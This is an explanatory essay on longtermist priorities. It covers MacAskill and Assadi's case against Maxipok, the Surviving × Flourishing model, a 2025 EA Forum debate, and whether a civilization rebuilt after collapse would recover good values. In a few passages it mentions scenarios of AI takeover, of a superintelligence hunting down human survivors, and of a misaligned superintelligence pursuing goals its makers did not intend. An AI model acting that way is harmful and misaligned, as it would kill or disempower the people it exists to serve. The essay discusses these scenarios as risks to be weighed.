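MacAskill and Assadi call the first product the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making catastrophe less likely with the quality of surviving futures held at the baseline. They call the second product the *trajectory impact*, the gain from making surviving futures better. If a future after existential catastrophe is worth zero, the action's expected value is *Px* × *Kx* and the baseline's is *Pb* × *Kb*. Subtracting the baseline's value from the action's, then adding and subtracting *Px* × *Kb*, gives the formula.

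In their main example, the strong world government mentioned earlier, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A world government would remove that risk but permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at every future time. The probability of survival is 0.99 without the world government (*Pb*) and 1 with it (*Px*). If a surviving future is worth 1 without the world government (*Kb*), it is worth 0.95 with it (*Kx*). The existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government, because it makes existential catastrophe less likely.

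The answer would change if the risk were above 5%, because the government would then prevent more loss than it caused. It would also change if the government's harm were unlikely to last. If the harm had a 20% chance of being permanent and negligible long-term effects otherwise, the expected loss would fall to 1%, which equals the gain.

A single counterexample does little to undermine a rule of thumb, so MacAskill and Assadi test a more precise version of Maxipok. Under this version, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is close to the best overall must also be nearly as close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need to have at least 88% of the greatest possible impact on existential risk.

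This version would hold if *Dichotomy* were true, meaning that the future will be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, whatever anyone does. Dichotomy supports Maxipok if we can change the odds between the two groups of futures, and if differences within each group are tiny compared with the gap between them. A world government could not then cause a 5% loss. It would either barely matter or raise the chance of a near-worthless future, which would make it an existential risk itself.

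Three arguments support Dichotomy, although it seems doubtful at first because a dictator nobody could remove might create almost anything from a paradise to a hell.

### Convergence on good societies

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would keep improving until they were close to ideal. A society able to reach 1% of the best possible value might go on to reach 90%. If he is right, the censorship and hereditary rank left by the imagined nuclear war would either disappear in time or be bad enough to keep civilization from ever getting close to ideal.

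MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good but not care. If moral knowledge would change the dictator's goals, the dictator could choose never to acquire it. Even without a dictator, people might act on self-interest or a mistaken ideology, or earlier decisions might prevent them from doing what they now think is right.

An argument from economics makes convergence more plausible. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the sum of what they get from spending on themselves and what they get from spending on moral goals. Each extra dollar of personal spending brings less satisfaction than the last, but each dollar of moral spending brings about the same amount. In an invented example, someone who wants to spend only the first $1,000 on themselves would give nothing away if they had $1,000, but would spend 99.9% on moral goals if they had $1 million. As civilization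 grew richer, even people with weak moral motives would spend most of their resources on moral goals.

Yet some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as a wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. Competition for status can also absorb any amount of wealth if many people each want to be the richest. And people with sincere moral goals can be wrong about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi imagine such people filling space with temples to their favourite god.

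A reader who replied to *Against Maxipok*, a January 2026 forum summary of the paper, thought that moral motives might still lead to similar outcomes. People who want to do whatever is right will be unsure what that is, so sharing evidence should bring their opinions closer together. The reader noted that this fails for people with fixed causes. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information won't make them want the same thing.

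The argument for convergence therefore works only if future decision-makers are powerful, morally curious and willing to change their minds. They may well be, and the dictator example doesn't show that this is unlikely. But Dichotomy requires convergence to be nearly certain, and the argument makes it only plausible.

### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy could also hold if value has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives. Few people would give up this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that it has a good part of the value of the best possible future.

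In one version of this view, value keeps rising with everyone's total wellbeing but never passes a limit, as with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which levels off at 1. If the utopia contains 2 units of wellbeing, its value is tanh(2), or about 0.964. Ten times as much wellbeing would raise the value only to about 1. A 5% cut in wellbeing would reduce it to tanh(1.9), or about 0.956, a loss of only 0.8%. So if the world government lowered wellbeing by 5%, removing the 1% extinction risk would be worth that loss, and Maxipok would be correct.

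This works only if the limit is in a narrow range. If the present world is already near the limit, a long future can add little value, and if the limit is very high, many surviving civilizations will fall far short of it. MacAskill and Assadi also find it absurd that, if the limit applies to everyone's wellbeing, the value of our actions depends on how happy ancient societies or distant aliens were. And if the universe already contains a vast amount of wellbeing, humanity's whole future would move the total only slightly along the curve. A short stretch of a curve is almost straight, so doubling humanity's wellbeing would add almost twice as much value, and the reason for Dichotomy would disappear.

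They think terrible futures pose a worse problem. A hell ten times as large seems much worse, which suggests that badness has no limit even if goodness does. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If goodness stops increasing near the level of the utopia while badness grows with every star system, even a 1 in 10²² chance of filling them all with suffering could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who believed this might favour extinction, contrary to Maxipok.

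Defenders of a limit on goodness have a reason to limit badness too, which would weaken the calculation. Philosophers adopt limits on value partly to avoid *fanaticism*, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide everything. With a limit on goodness alone, tiny chances of enormous suffering could still decide everything. A reply to *Against Maxipok* also argued that vast numbers of people would not live lives worse than death if they were free to end them. But that argument doesn't cover animals, or conscious software whose owners could restart it.

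MacAskill himself is drawn to the idea that value has an upper limit. In a written discussion on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, he found it problematic to give up a guaranteed paradise in the solar system for a 10% chance of one twenty times as large and a 90% chance of extinction (Tremlett, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, 2025). If value rises in proportion to size, the gamble has twice the expected value. But he thought views on which additional size adds less and less value also had serious problems, and he wasn't excited about any position.

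### The best uses of resources

A third defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of matter and energy may be vastly better than almost anything else a civilization is likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever computing material produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilization would either make valorium and have an enormously good future, or do something else and achieve comparatively little. Their exact version requires the best uses to be, on average, more than a thousand times as good as the other positive uses that civilization might plausibly choose.

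People don't arrange atoms at random, so a valuable future isn't necessarily unlikely just because almost every possible arrangement of atoms is worthless. General Motors can make working cars, even though almost no arrangements of metal and plastic are working cars, because it arranges the materials deliberately.

The evidence from human experience is mixed on how much better the best experiences can be. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the bliss before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. People also seem reluctant to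 exchange ten years as good as their best moments for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, even though the gamble would have the higher expected value if that experience were more than a thousand times better.

This evidence doesn't settle what future minds could feel. Evolution made terrible pain much easier to produce than great joy, probably because an animal can lose its life in seconds but can't gain anything comparable as quickly. Minds designed for happiness might not have that limitation. Even so, a ratio of two in a survey is far below a ratio of a thousand, and the survey has little bearing on value if beauty, knowledge or freedom matter apart from pleasure. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right.

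### Divided resources and uncertainty

They also give two general arguments against Dichotomy. The first is that different groups may control different parts of the future. If groups that produce valorium hold 30% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. It could equally be worth 10% or 70%. The same applies if only some societies converge on good values. Slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values would then improve the future without preventing an existential catastrophe.

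A reader of *Against Maxipok* pointed out that dividing resources among a huge number of groups might have the opposite effect. Suppose 10,000 groups have equal shares and each independently has a 10% chance of making valorium. The total will almost certainly be between 9% and 11% of the maximum. Surviving futures would then be nearly equal in value, and avoiding extinction before the division might matter most.

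But a predictable outcome can still change. If better education or laws before the division raised each group's chance from 10% to 11%, the expected value of the future would rise by a tenth. The groups would also share a history, so their choices would probably not be independent. If a brutal postwar government shaped all their values, its influence would not average out.

The other general argument rests on uncertainty. Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how much better the best uses of resources are than others. If futures cluster at the extremes of value under some plausible theories and are spread out under others, a person who gives weight to all of these theories should assign some probability to futures of intermediate value.

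MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick, because expected value depends on stakes as well as probabilities. If the best futures would be far better on theories that imply Dichotomy, those theories could dominate the calculation even if they are unlikely. This might be true of the valorium theory under some ways of comparing value between moral theories, though philosophers haven't agreed on which way is right. MacAskill and Assadi object that the same reasoning would give even more weight to a theory on which the best uses were 100,000 times better than the rest, and still more to one on which they were ten billion times better, until the expected value was no longer finite. That is a good reason to distrust these ways of comparing theories, though it doesn't identify the correct one.

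Dichotomy still matters in practice even if we are uncertain about it. In the world-government case, suppose the 5% loss would be negligible if Dichotomy is true, and survival is worth the same either way. Someone 90% confident in Dichotomy would then expect a loss of 0.5% and should accept the government to remove a 1% risk. Someone less than 80% confident should refuse. MacAskill and Assadi show that near certainty is unjustified, but not that confidence should be below 80%.

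All these comparisons also assume that effects other than extinction can last. If those effects all fade, preventing extinction is the only way to change the long-term future.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Several replies to *Against Maxipok* defended weaker claims than the one it criticized. One reader argued that a rule of thumb can't be false and can only give good answers more or less often than other rules. Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. The reader also proposed a more modest form of Dichotomy, in which most changes that could be locked in, have predictable effects on total value and take civilization away from the best outcomes may leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible. Those changes would then already be existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would cover most of the cases that matter.

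This is a better defence of Maxipok than strict Dichotomy because it allows for exceptions, such as a future divided between good and bad societies. But it is a claim about the typical size of lasting losses, and the reader offered it as an intuition.

The same reader complained that MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that their alternative, working on "grand challenges", does better in practice. Grand challenges are events where the surrounding decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. Another reader thought Maxipok was easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or ways of making decisions to make permanent. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to choose good permanent institutions. It matters less for some of MacAskill and Assadi's other proposals,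 such as requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically or temporarily banning claims on resources in space, because countries can agree to leave a question open even if they disagree about the answer.

In *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, the philosopher Fin Moorhouse, who has written with MacAskill on these questions, described Maxipok and the advice to aim for great futures as rival shortcuts for finding the action with the highest expected value. A reader asked why anyone should aim at an ideal society that we will probably miss, when we could steadily improve the one we have. Moorhouse agreed that maximizing the chance of a great future could be a mistake, for example if it meant giving one group enormous power and hoping that it chose well. He hoped that the two approaches would lead to similar actions in practice, since both seem to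 give reasons to prevent dangerous concentrations of power.

### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill also gives rough numbers in his case for improving the future. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) is the first in a series of essays that use the Surviving × Flourishing approximation described earlier. In these essays, Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid a near-total loss this century, measured as a share of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach.

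In the essay's main illustration, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising Flourishing to 100% without changing the chance of survival would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

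The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. In general, the gain from solving Flourishing completely, divided by the gain from solving Surviving completely, is

Surviving × (1 − Flourishing) / ((1 − Surviving) × Flourishing).

A separate comparison is how much good one extra percentage point of each would do, and that ratio is Surviving / Flourishing. In *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures*, MacAskill (2026) considers values from the first row of this table to the last.

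| Surviving | Flourishing | Ratio for solving each problem completely | Ratio for one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 | 99 |

The large ratios come mostly from how far the future is likely to fall short of the ideal, so they don't show that lasting damage is 36 times as bad as extinction. In the 80% and 10% case, extinction would remove all 8 points of expected value, and damage that left the future better than nothing could not remove more. Equal proportional cuts to Flourishing and to the chance of survival are equally bad, so a war that reduced Flourishing from 10% to 9% would be as bad as one that reduced the chance of survival from 80% to 72%.

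The model also defines catastrophe very narrowly. MacAskill counts a future as nearly worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100%. A tyranny worth 0.5% would count as surviving, even if it replaced a future expected to reach 10% and so destroyed 95% of that future's value. Greaves would call such a regime an existential catastrophe. Some of the apparent importance of Flourishing therefore comes from disasters that people following Maxipok already try to prevent.

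The worlds most likely to suffer a catastrophe may also have the least promising futures. In MacAskill's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. The averages are a 20% risk and 10% Flourishing. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run. Expected Flourishing is then only 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what the averages suggest. MacAskill concedes that higher risk could sometimes go with a better future instead. For example, if computers can do far more with the same hardware than they do now, an AI takeover might be more likely, but a future that avoided one might also be more valuable.

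How much effort a problem deserves depends on its size, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress a given amount of effort makes. MacAskill guesses that falling short of flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as failing to survive. He also guesses that it is 10 to 100 times as neglected and that work on it is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors roughly cancel out. Because all three guesses are rough, he concludes only that work on flourishing and work on survival have broadly similar priority.

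Some later commentary repeats the logical point without adding evidence for these guesses. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* notes that an action's value need not be proportional to its effect on survival, because actions also differ in how they affect futures in which civilization survives. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wrote in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* that the essays had dramatically changed his view of the best thing to do, and disclosed that he now works for Forethought.

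### The 2025 debate about priorities

Tractability was central to the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held from March 17 to 23, 2025. Readers voted on whether an extra person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction than by increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive. Tremlett (2025) explained in *Discussion Thread* that "we" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, so if AI killed every human and then built its own civilization, that could count as survival. Under this definition, most AI safety work counted as improving futures in which "we" survive, and at least one voter said he had ignored the definition.

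The definition of extinction also makes the participants' risk estimates hard to compare. In the Tremlett symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of literal extinction of intelligent life this century well below 1%. Greg Colbourn, a donor who supports a moratorium on advanced AI, put it at about 90% without one. But Colbourn doubted that AI successors would count as life or matter morally, so the two disagreed partly about what counts as extinction.

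OscarD, a participant in the debate, argued that preventing extinction will attract a broader coalition than changing the long-term trajectory. More allies make the work easier, but other ways of improving the future are then more neglected. MacAskill agreed, and thought the neglect mattered more than the easier work. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. He saw no comparable demand for making good use of resources outside the solar system, for example. Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate, replied that officials use the $10 million figure to compare ordinary safety measures, and doubted that it means much for a catastrophe this large.

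Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a different reason to prioritize preventing extinction. Extinction is permanent, whereas later events can undo an improvement in values or institutions unless something locks it in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, but he said he hadn't thought about it much, and neither of them offered a calculation.

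In Tremlett's thread, a voter writing as Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Tremlett added that moral uncertainty favours preventing extinction, because most moral views support it, whereas futures he would have found acceptable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. Zach Groff voted the other way. He thought a future without extinction would probably be good, but was more confident that improving it would be good, and suspected that this was not much less tractable than preventing extinction. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, saw no benefit in creating future people for their own sake but cared how well their lives would go. On his view, extinction mainly harms the billions of people it would kill, while a worse future could harm vastly more people.

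The case for prioritizing extinction prevention is strongest when the alternative is an ambitious attempt to choose civilization's future values, and much weaker when the alternative is preventing a nuclear war that humanity would survive. The vote's wording counted preventing the lasting damage from such a war as improving futures in which humanity survives, but people don't need to agree on an ideal society, or care about the distant future, to want to avoid the war. Peter Wildeford observed in the thread that much everyday policy work on global catastrophic risks covers many threats besides extinction.

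## Why might a civilization that rebuilds end up on a worse path?

After a nuclear war that left survivors, humanity could still die out, or live on without ever rebuilding industry. It could also rebuild everything but have worse prospects than before the war. Researchers who study collapse have mostly asked whether people would survive and whether industry would return, and have found both likely. They have done much less work on whether the rebuilt society would be as good, although a worse society may account for most of the long-term loss.

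### Would enough people survive?

In an EA Forum post on the collapse of civilization, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) considers three catastrophes and judges how likely each is to end humanity within about a generation. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water and power, for more than six months.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
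|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, a more severe nuclear winter, biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Survivors could live on leftover food and supplies for between a year and a decade, which would give them time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers who already grow their own food. However, Rodriguez describes well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people thrived. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. Farmers on their own land wouldn't have that problem after a pandemic, but a nuclear winter could change conditions so much that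 their local knowledge no longer worked.

Rodriguez's strongest argument is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in eight groups of a million, each with the same 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all eight would be 0.99⁸, or 92%, but she finds it implausible that a group of a million would be so likely to die out.

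This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez warns that it understates the risk if they are linked. If one worldwide danger, such as a persistent engineered disease, had a 5% chance of killing every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were.

Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. She calls her work a first step and spent only five to ten hours on the section about living without critical systems. She leaves out inescapable dystopias and extinction from a second catastrophe or after centuries of stagnation.

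### Would industry return?

In a draft written in 2019 and 2020 and released in 2022, Rodriguez considers a pessimistic case in which the survivors' descendants lose both industry and farming. Farming began independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, so she expects it to return wherever the climate allows. Whether industry would return is harder to judge, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once, in Britain, and then spread too quickly to show whether other regions would have industrialized on their own. Historians disagree about whether the Roman Empire or Song dynasty China came close to industrializing.

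With only one case to go on, Rodriguez guesses that a farming society takes 10,000 years on average to industrialize. She assumes the chance of industrializing is the same every year, which gives an exponential distribution. Under these assumptions, there is a 90% chance that industry appears between 500 and 30,000 years after farming. In her pessimistic version, the average wait is 90,000 years.

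Survivors would have advantages the first farmers lacked, including scrap metal, machines to take apart, and books. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper lasts. Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at Forethought, expects people to invest heavily in recovering old knowledge, because anyone who knew which technologies had worked before could make a fortune. But having examples doesn't always help. Rodriguez notes that islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and that people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete and didn't recover it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing.

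Allowing for these advantages, Rodriguez estimates that recovery would take between 100 and 3,700 years in the better case and between 1,000 and 33,000 in the worse one. She assumes that only a natural extinction could prevent recovery, and she sets the annual chance of such an extinction at 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The risk is then about 0.01% over a century of rebuilding and nearly 4% over 33,000 years. She puts the probability of recovery between 97% and 99.99%.

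Those odds show only that survivors would probably have enough time to rebuild. They don't include the chance of stagnating permanently or of dying from human-made weapons while rebuilding. When Rodriguez released the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably quite wrong and said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

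A rebuilding civilization might also lack fuel. According to A Happier World's video summary, MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) also concludes that humanity would probably recover from losing 99% of its people, though perhaps only after centuries. But the 80 million survivors would find it very hard to industrialize if earlier generations had burned all the easily accessible coal. Rodriguez is less worried. She points out that a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850. However, a mine that produces coal that fast will eventually run out, and Rodriguez is much less sure that resources would last through many collapses.

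Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that every civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, which might dramatically reduce the next one's chance of flourishing. For Arepo, success requires more than a return to industry, because a civilization that never leaves Earth would not be enough. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* likewise divides the future into stages, from preindustrial life through industry and a dangerous period of advanced technology to settling other stars, so a society could rebuild its factories and still fail at a later stage.

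### Recovering technology without recovering values

In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?* (2022), Will Aldred asked readers of the EA Forum to imagine that civilization collapses in 100 worlds much like this one and that technology fully recovers in all of them. Aldred then asked in how many of these worlds humanity would have worse, similar or better values than before.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for the book *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), called extinction after a collapse and permanent collapse both unlikely, though possible, in a comment on the post by A Happier World. He was more concerned about which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. *Population After a Catastrophe*, which studies how birth rates would affect recovery, predicts that recovered worlds would have very different values from today's.

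Brian Tomasik argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) that technology may return more reliably than good institutions because states compete. A state that falls behind in technology risks losing wars to its rivals, so the survivors' descendants would be under pressure to advance. Tomasik sees less competitive pressure towards democracy and cites China as a country that has become technologically advanced without it.

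### Beckstead's argument about catastrophes that leave survivors

Doubts about recovery also led Nick Beckstead to guess, in his 2015 post for GiveWell, that survivable catastrophes and extinction events pose about the same total threat. He calls a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people a *level 1 event*, and one that kills everyone a *level 2 event*. He was answering people who focused almost entirely on level 2 events because they expected humanity to recover from anything less.

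Tomasik quotes figures from a 2008 survey that allow a rough test. The percentages are participants' median estimates of the probability of each outcome before 2100. The last column applies the break-even rule by dividing the chance of extinction by the chance that more than a billion people die but humanity survives.

| Danger | More than 1 billion dead | Extinction | Loss fraction at which the two risks are equal |
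|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% | 15% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | 100% |

Beckstead's argument holds easily for natural pandemics and is plausible for nuclear war. On these estimates, it fails for nanotechnology weapons, because it would require the survivors to lose the entire value of the future. However, his threshold of hundreds of millions of deaths is lower than the survey's one billion, so it covers more catastrophes, and the true break-even points would be lower.

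Beckstead made an exception for advanced AI, where he thought extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser, then a GiveWell analyst, had argued that people in stocked bunkers could survive a nuclear war or a virus, but that a superintelligent machine could hunt them down. The main lesser catastrophe Beckstead had in mind was people using powerful AI to disrupt world politics. Carl Shulman added in a comment that human extinction caused by AI wouldn't necessarily end technological civilization, because the AI might build its own. The loss would then depend on how much less valuable the AI's civilization was than the one it replaced.

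The argument also requires a reason to doubt that civilization would fully recover. Beckstead first notes that nobody knows why the last few centuries brought so much scientific and social progress, including the abolition of slavery and greater equality for women. He asked historians whether this progress was inevitable. David Christian thought that a species able to pass on so much knowledge would almost inevitably learn to use fossil fuels. Joel Mokyr argued that modern technology was not inevitable, and that no country would have developed antibiotics, computers or nuclear reactors without Europe's unusual scientific culture.

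Humanity also has almost no experience of a comparable shock. The Black Death came before this rapid progress began, and the world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed about 5% of the world's population or less. Beckstead compares humanity to someone who knows little about trees and is looking after a redwood sapling. If a storm tore off 40% of the sapling's branches, the owner couldn't be confident that it would still grow to its full height.

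Such ignorance is a good reason not to be certain of recovery, but we can't tell from it whether the chance of lasting damage is 2% or 40%. Beckstead goes further by listing specific ways a catastrophe could harm the distant future, some of which he calls very speculative.

### A long scientific stall

Science depends on skills that researchers mostly teach in person, on students able to learn them, on inventors who can put discoveries to use, and on institutions that pay for the work. Much of this is concentrated in a few places. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest could halt scientific progress for decades or end scientific culture.

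The halt would be the "risky stall" described earlier, because humanity would remain exposed to other dangers. On Rodriguez's figures, a century of waiting adds only about 1 chance in 8,700 of natural extinction, so the danger comes almost entirely from human-made threats. Beckstead points out that people can keep using and spreading old inventions after they have stopped making new ones. For example, survivors might still be able to release an engineered disease but not develop a vaccine. The risk would be worse if the catastrophe came after another generation of biological weapons had been developed.

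A stall would also give slower problems time to become permanent. People might burn nearly all the fossil fuels before finding replacements, and the climate might keep warming for centuries without new technology to deal with it. If a second collapse followed, the next survivors would have a harder time than the first. If scientific culture never returned, humanity might never develop the technology to settle space, which would be permanent stagnation even if everyone on Earth lived reasonably well.

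### Who would govern the recovered world?

Beckstead also worries that a catastrophe might weaken open societies more than authoritarian ones. A dictatorship with as much influence as the United States had in 2015 could suppress science, or use advanced technology to make its power permanent. Values could deteriorate even without a single dominant regime. Modern societies seem to reinforce their own tolerance and equality, and a society built on other values might reinforce those just as well. Beckstead thinks that as cultures become more connected, a harmful one could more easily take over the world, and that it could last even if humanity settled the stars.

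In 2025, MacAskill thought that today's world is more democratic than we should expect if history were rerun, so a civilization rebuilt from scratch would probably be less democratic. He also expected people after a catastrophe to be less trusting, cooperative and impartial.

In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) replies that both writers are too confident. The United States and Europe would be major targets in a nuclear war, but so would Russia and China. The places likely to suffer least are Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which are far from most targets and unusually democratic. OscarD relied partly on answers from AI models for this list, though a study of severe loss of sunlight also found Australia and New Zealand among the most resilient countries. This is a good argument about nuclear war,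 but a pandemic could affect very different places.

OscarD also looked at how often democracy has emerged. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, listed 74 major civilizations and scored how democratic each was and whether it had learned democracy from others. OscarD checked the doubtful cases and found about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala in Mexico. At that rate, at least one of a few dozen separate states would probably develop some democratic features after a collapse. OscarD considers this weak evidence, and one democracy among dozens would make little difference unless it came to lead the others.

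A brutal state could come to dominate a recovering world before inclusive political institutions gave other societies an advantage. OscarD appeals to *Why Nations Fail* (2012), in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that countries with such institutions grow more in the long run. If so, democracies would be the most likely to industrialize again and spread across the world. But according to a passage that Tomasik quotes on the same book, institutions that let a few people exploit everyone else can also produce growth while an economy is far from the technological frontier. Survivors would be in that position for most of their recovery, copying machines that earlier generations had invented, and inclusive institutions might help a society only after it had caught up.

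Memory may be a better reason for hope. If recovery took decades or a few centuries, people in Australia or New Zealand would probably still remember democracy and want it back, and they might also remember why slavery was wrong. OscarD adds that ruthless people might do well by looting in the first months, but cooperative communities would probably survive better over several years. Overall, OscarD expects values about as good as today's but somewhat less democracy.

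A commenter, Denkenberger, suggested that good values might recover too late. The world might become more vulnerable to a totalitarian government that could make itself permanent. Or values might be worse only briefly, but in that time people might build advanced AI that adopted those values and kept them in force. Temporary damage could therefore become permanent even if OscarD is right about the usual course of recovery.

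### War, cooperation and dangerous technology

Beckstead expects that a severe catastrophe would also put international peace at risk. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers on a secret biological weapons programme. If states became more violent while technology kept advancing, a programme of that size could produce much more destructive weapons, and humanity might already be too weak to survive them.

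He also worries about inventions that nobody can undo. A misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, seems more likely to come from less capable scientists working for a dictator in a violent world than from careful scientists in an open society. He has similar fears about advanced genetic enhancement and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of Earth's climate. These later catastrophes would require new technology, so a faster recovery could bring them sooner.

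Tomasik's analysis centres on cooperation. He argues that almost every kind of disaster makes war more likely, and that war makes countries develop technology quickly, take risks to get it first, and distrust their rivals. His main precedent is nuclear weapons, which the United States built during the Second World War and the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. India, Pakistan and Israel all began their programmes because of conflicts with neighbours.

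Tomasik fears that countries would race in the same way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Governments in a hurry would use whatever system worked instead of negotiating, as they could in peacetime, over what it should do and whose values it should respect. Tomasik is mainly concerned with suffering, and he guesses that the race could make the future 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000% worse, a range too wide to give much idea of the size of the loss. He also expected governments to build or control AGI, but private companies have led its development so far, so competition can be intense even without a war.

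Tomasik concedes that much of history may be inevitable. Intelligent people might always discover that compromise benefits everyone, and a society may need to be fairly peaceful before it can become advanced. But agreements also depend on institutions, values and what each side expects of the other, and a disaster can change all of these. Tomasik thinks there is well over a one-in-three chance that our actions could decide whether countries avoid an AGI race. He describes a catastrophe that sets civilization far back as a roll of the dice on the conditions from which society develops again. Because today's world is humane by historical standards, he expects there is more to lose than to gain.

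### Could a catastrophe improve the future?

One argument that a rebuilt civilization might do better is that the catastrophe would serve as a warning. Beckstead replied that people learn mainly about the danger that hurt them. A commenter, Sören Mindermann, objected that the 1918 influenza may have taught people little about nuclear weapons because it didn't result from countries failing to coordinate. He argued that a disaster that did result from such a failure might teach them to cooperate on other dangers too. Beckstead doubted this because many terrible wars have involved failures of coordination but seem to have done little to help countries cooperate on climate change.

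Tomasik thinks that, on balance, violence usually leads to more violence, as the First World War led to the Second. He does find some support for the idea that danger brings people together. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, two hostile groups of campers began to cooperate when they faced problems that neither could solve alone, and after the Second World War countries founded the United Nations to prevent another. Colin Rust, another commenter on Beckstead's post, added that crises tend to cluster because environmental disasters and wars can cause each other.

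A catastrophe might also leave humanity wiser by the time it developed dangerous technology, if it set industry back further than science or social progress. Beckstead replied that people can do little to prepare for an invention that is decades away, because they don't yet know what work it will require. He put more weight on the quality of the people and institutions in charge when it arrives. Mindermann answered that extra centuries could improve those people and institutions. Beckstead accepted this, but saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than social progress.

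This disagreement depends on how well civilization would otherwise do. Beckstead thought it was likely to be reasonably well prepared for the dangers ahead, so a major disruption could raise the risk by more than it could lower it. Mindermann pointed out that someone who expects institutions to be unready for technologies such as AI might see a delay as the only way to a good outcome. However, that person would also need to believe that the rebuilt institutions would be better, and the society that emerges from a collapse wouldn't necessarily be ready either.

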